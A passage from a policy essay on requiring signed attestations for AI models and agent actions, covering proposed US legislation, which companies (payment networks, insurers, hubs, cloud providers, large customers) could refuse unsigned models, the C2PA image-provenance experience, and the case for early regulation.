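The original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, would let a new regulator set "the approaches, formats, and procedures" for developers' reports. The regulator could use this power to require signed, machine-readable reports, or could accept PDFs. Developers would have to explain how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification, which would count as a critical safety incident. A developer that kept signed digests of its weights could detect such a modification.

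The July text would also make large developers hire an outside auditor every year, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The bill counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so Quayside and Ternworks would have no duties even if their changes to gannet made it dangerous. For the very largest developers, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes continuing assessment by a licensed organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Such access is more useful than a signed summary, but it does not show the assessor whether the developer altered a record beforehand.

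Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises that under the SAFE AI Act safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The federal self-attestation form was such a promise. The new draft goes much further than inspecting paperwork. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require a certain level of human oversight. To enforce these rules, evaluators would need reliable records of computing use and of what a company's own research agents had done. The cloud provider that rents out the chips could supply those records, as could a gateway that the research team does not control.

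The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Liability would give Northlight a reason to keep proof that a customer had changed gannet before it caused harm, but less reason to preserve a signed record of its own mistake. A firm that expects lawsuits may keep only the records that help it, unless a law or contract requires the others.

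Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. External auditors may be in place sooner, because the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If those auditors required signed records for their approval, they could create demand for attestations before Congress passes anything.

### Companies that could refuse

Several kinds of company could also turn away an unsigned model or an unrecorded action.

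| Company | Where it could refuse | Why it might | Why it might not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider | When a customer loads a model or connects an agent | Fewer tampered models on its machines | Customers can move to a less strict rival |
| Model hub | When someone uploads or downloads a model | Fewer fakes and altered copies | Most existing models would fail |
| Payment network | When an agent tries to pay | Fewer disputed payments | It loses the fee on every refused sale |
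| Insurer | When it sells a policy or pays a claim | Better evidence of who caused a loss | It cannot yet tell how much signatures reduce losses |
| Large customer | When it signs a contract or installs a model | It bears the loss itself | Few suppliers can comply |

Payment networks have the best combination of power and motive to require attestations. They already decide who pays when a cardholder disputes a charge, and they can change that rule without banning anything. In October 2015 the US card networks still let shops swipe cards, but moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chip cards. A network could likewise make a shop bear the loss on an AI agent's purchase if the shop had no signed proof that the agent was authorized to buy.

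The technical parts exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and PayPal, uses "mandates" in which a buyer signs either the exact basket and price or the limits within which an agent may shop alone. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets an online shop check an agent's signature before dealing with it. Both protocols verify permission or identity before the purchase, so they do not replace a receipt for what happened. They also do not cover actions without a payment, such as deleting a database.

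Insurers have so far been more inclined to avoid AI risk than to ask for better evidence. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that uses them can refuse a claim whether or not the customer kept records. Insurers that do cover AI have a reason to ask about logs, and Morgan Lewis expects insurance questionnaires to include guidance like the G7 list. A questionnaire is a weak check by itself because the customer fills it in, but after a loss the insurer can ask for the records and refuse to pay if they don't exist.

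A hub such as Hugging Face could refuse unsigned uploads, but that would anger many of the people who supply its models. Signing uploads by default would cause it much less trouble, as it did for PyPI. Cloud providers are in a similar position. Google already sells a check that stops unapproved containers from starting, and customers choose whether to use it. A provider has more reason to be strict about models in its own catalogue, where its reputation is at stake, than about files customers bring.

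That leaves large customers, which have losses to avoid and can set conditions in their contracts. Morgan Lewis suggests that companies consider requiring vendors to update their AI SBOM whenever a model or dataset changes. A bank could also require the SBOM to contain the digest of the delivered model, and configure its servers to reject any other model. This works for models the bank runs itself, but with an online service it never receives the weights and would have to rely on hardware attestation or trust in the vendor. If several banks set their own requirements, those might also be incompatible. Otsuka and colleagues already find that vendors of agent identity products use incompatible credentials and delegation rules.

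### C2PA: signed images that lose their signatures

Much of this has already happened with signed data on images and video. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the start-up Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Its standard embeds a signed record, called a manifest, in an image or video file. The manifest is in effect an attestation. It holds a digest of the content and claims about its origin, for example that a certain camera took the picture or a certain AI model generated it.

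Producers adopted C2PA quickly. Leica sold the first camera with it in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI added C2PA data to its generated images, and Google, Meta and Amazon joined the coalition's leadership. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches the data to photographs automatically.

C2PA data often does not reach the viewer. Social networks usually compress uploads and discard embedded data, and compression also changes the digest. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. TikTok, which had announced in 2024 that it would use C2PA data to label AI content, showed no label. One video on eight platforms cannot show how often the data survives in general, but these platforms were among the largest in the world, and several of their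 owners belonged to the coalition.

Some of C2PA's designers therefore recommend adding an invisible watermark, which can survive compression and link to a stored copy of the manifest, though it only helps if someone checks for it.

A surviving signature can also be wrong. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera. Within weeks a photographer looking for flaws showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture that had come from elsewhere. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. As in the TanStack attack, a genuine signer had signed the wrong thing.

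Lawmakers first focused on the companies that generate content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires them to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, and Otsuka and colleagues gave August 2026 as its starting date. The Act does not prescribe C2PA or require social networks to preserve the mark. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check a file's metadata for a hidden label. California's AB 853, as passed in 2025, requires large platforms from January 2027 to detect widely used provenance data, show it to users and not remove it. It also bars hosting sites from knowingly offering AI generators that do not mark their output, which would give model hubs a legal reason to refuse a model.

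Neither the Chinese nor the Californian rule requires platforms to reject unmarked pictures. Such a requirement would exclude nearly every photograph ever taken. Viewers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing mark, and a forger can remove the mark from a picture that has one. Unlike software packages, most pictures also have no earlier release to compare them with.

Model signatures have the same problem with distributors, since a website that copies only the weights omits the separate signature file. Requiring Northlight to sign gannet would do little for the port authority if the hub didn't pass on the signature.

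### Should governments require attestations early?

Supporters of early rules can point to Maven Central, where maintainers signed nearly everything because the repository required it. Missing attestations are also harder to add later for AI than for ordinary software. Developers can rebuild an old package and sign it, but training records that nobody kept may be lost for good. A rule can also settle which of the rival formats for action receipts to use.

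*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, so government should do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. That order seems right because auditors will not invest in tools for verifying training records that no developer has to produce.

The objection is that a law could preserve whichever design is available first. If a government had put SLSA's 2021 levels into law, suppliers might still be working towards requirements that SLSA withdrew in 2023. Formats for action receipts are even less settled than those levels were.

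A premature rule can also reward paperwork. Large developers have lawyers to write model cards and sign declarations, while a small developer may spend on documents what it would otherwise spend on testing. OMB made this complaint about the self-attestation form, and it applies more strongly to claims nobody can check, such as a signed list of secret training data.

These objections are much weaker against digests and ordinary signatures, which have been stable for decades. A legislature could require both on documents that developers must already produce, such as the AI Act's test reports, and leave the detailed contents to a regulator who can revise them. The July FRONTIER text delegates formats this way. Delegation risks long delay, as with the purchasing regulation that the 2021 executive order left to the FAR Council.
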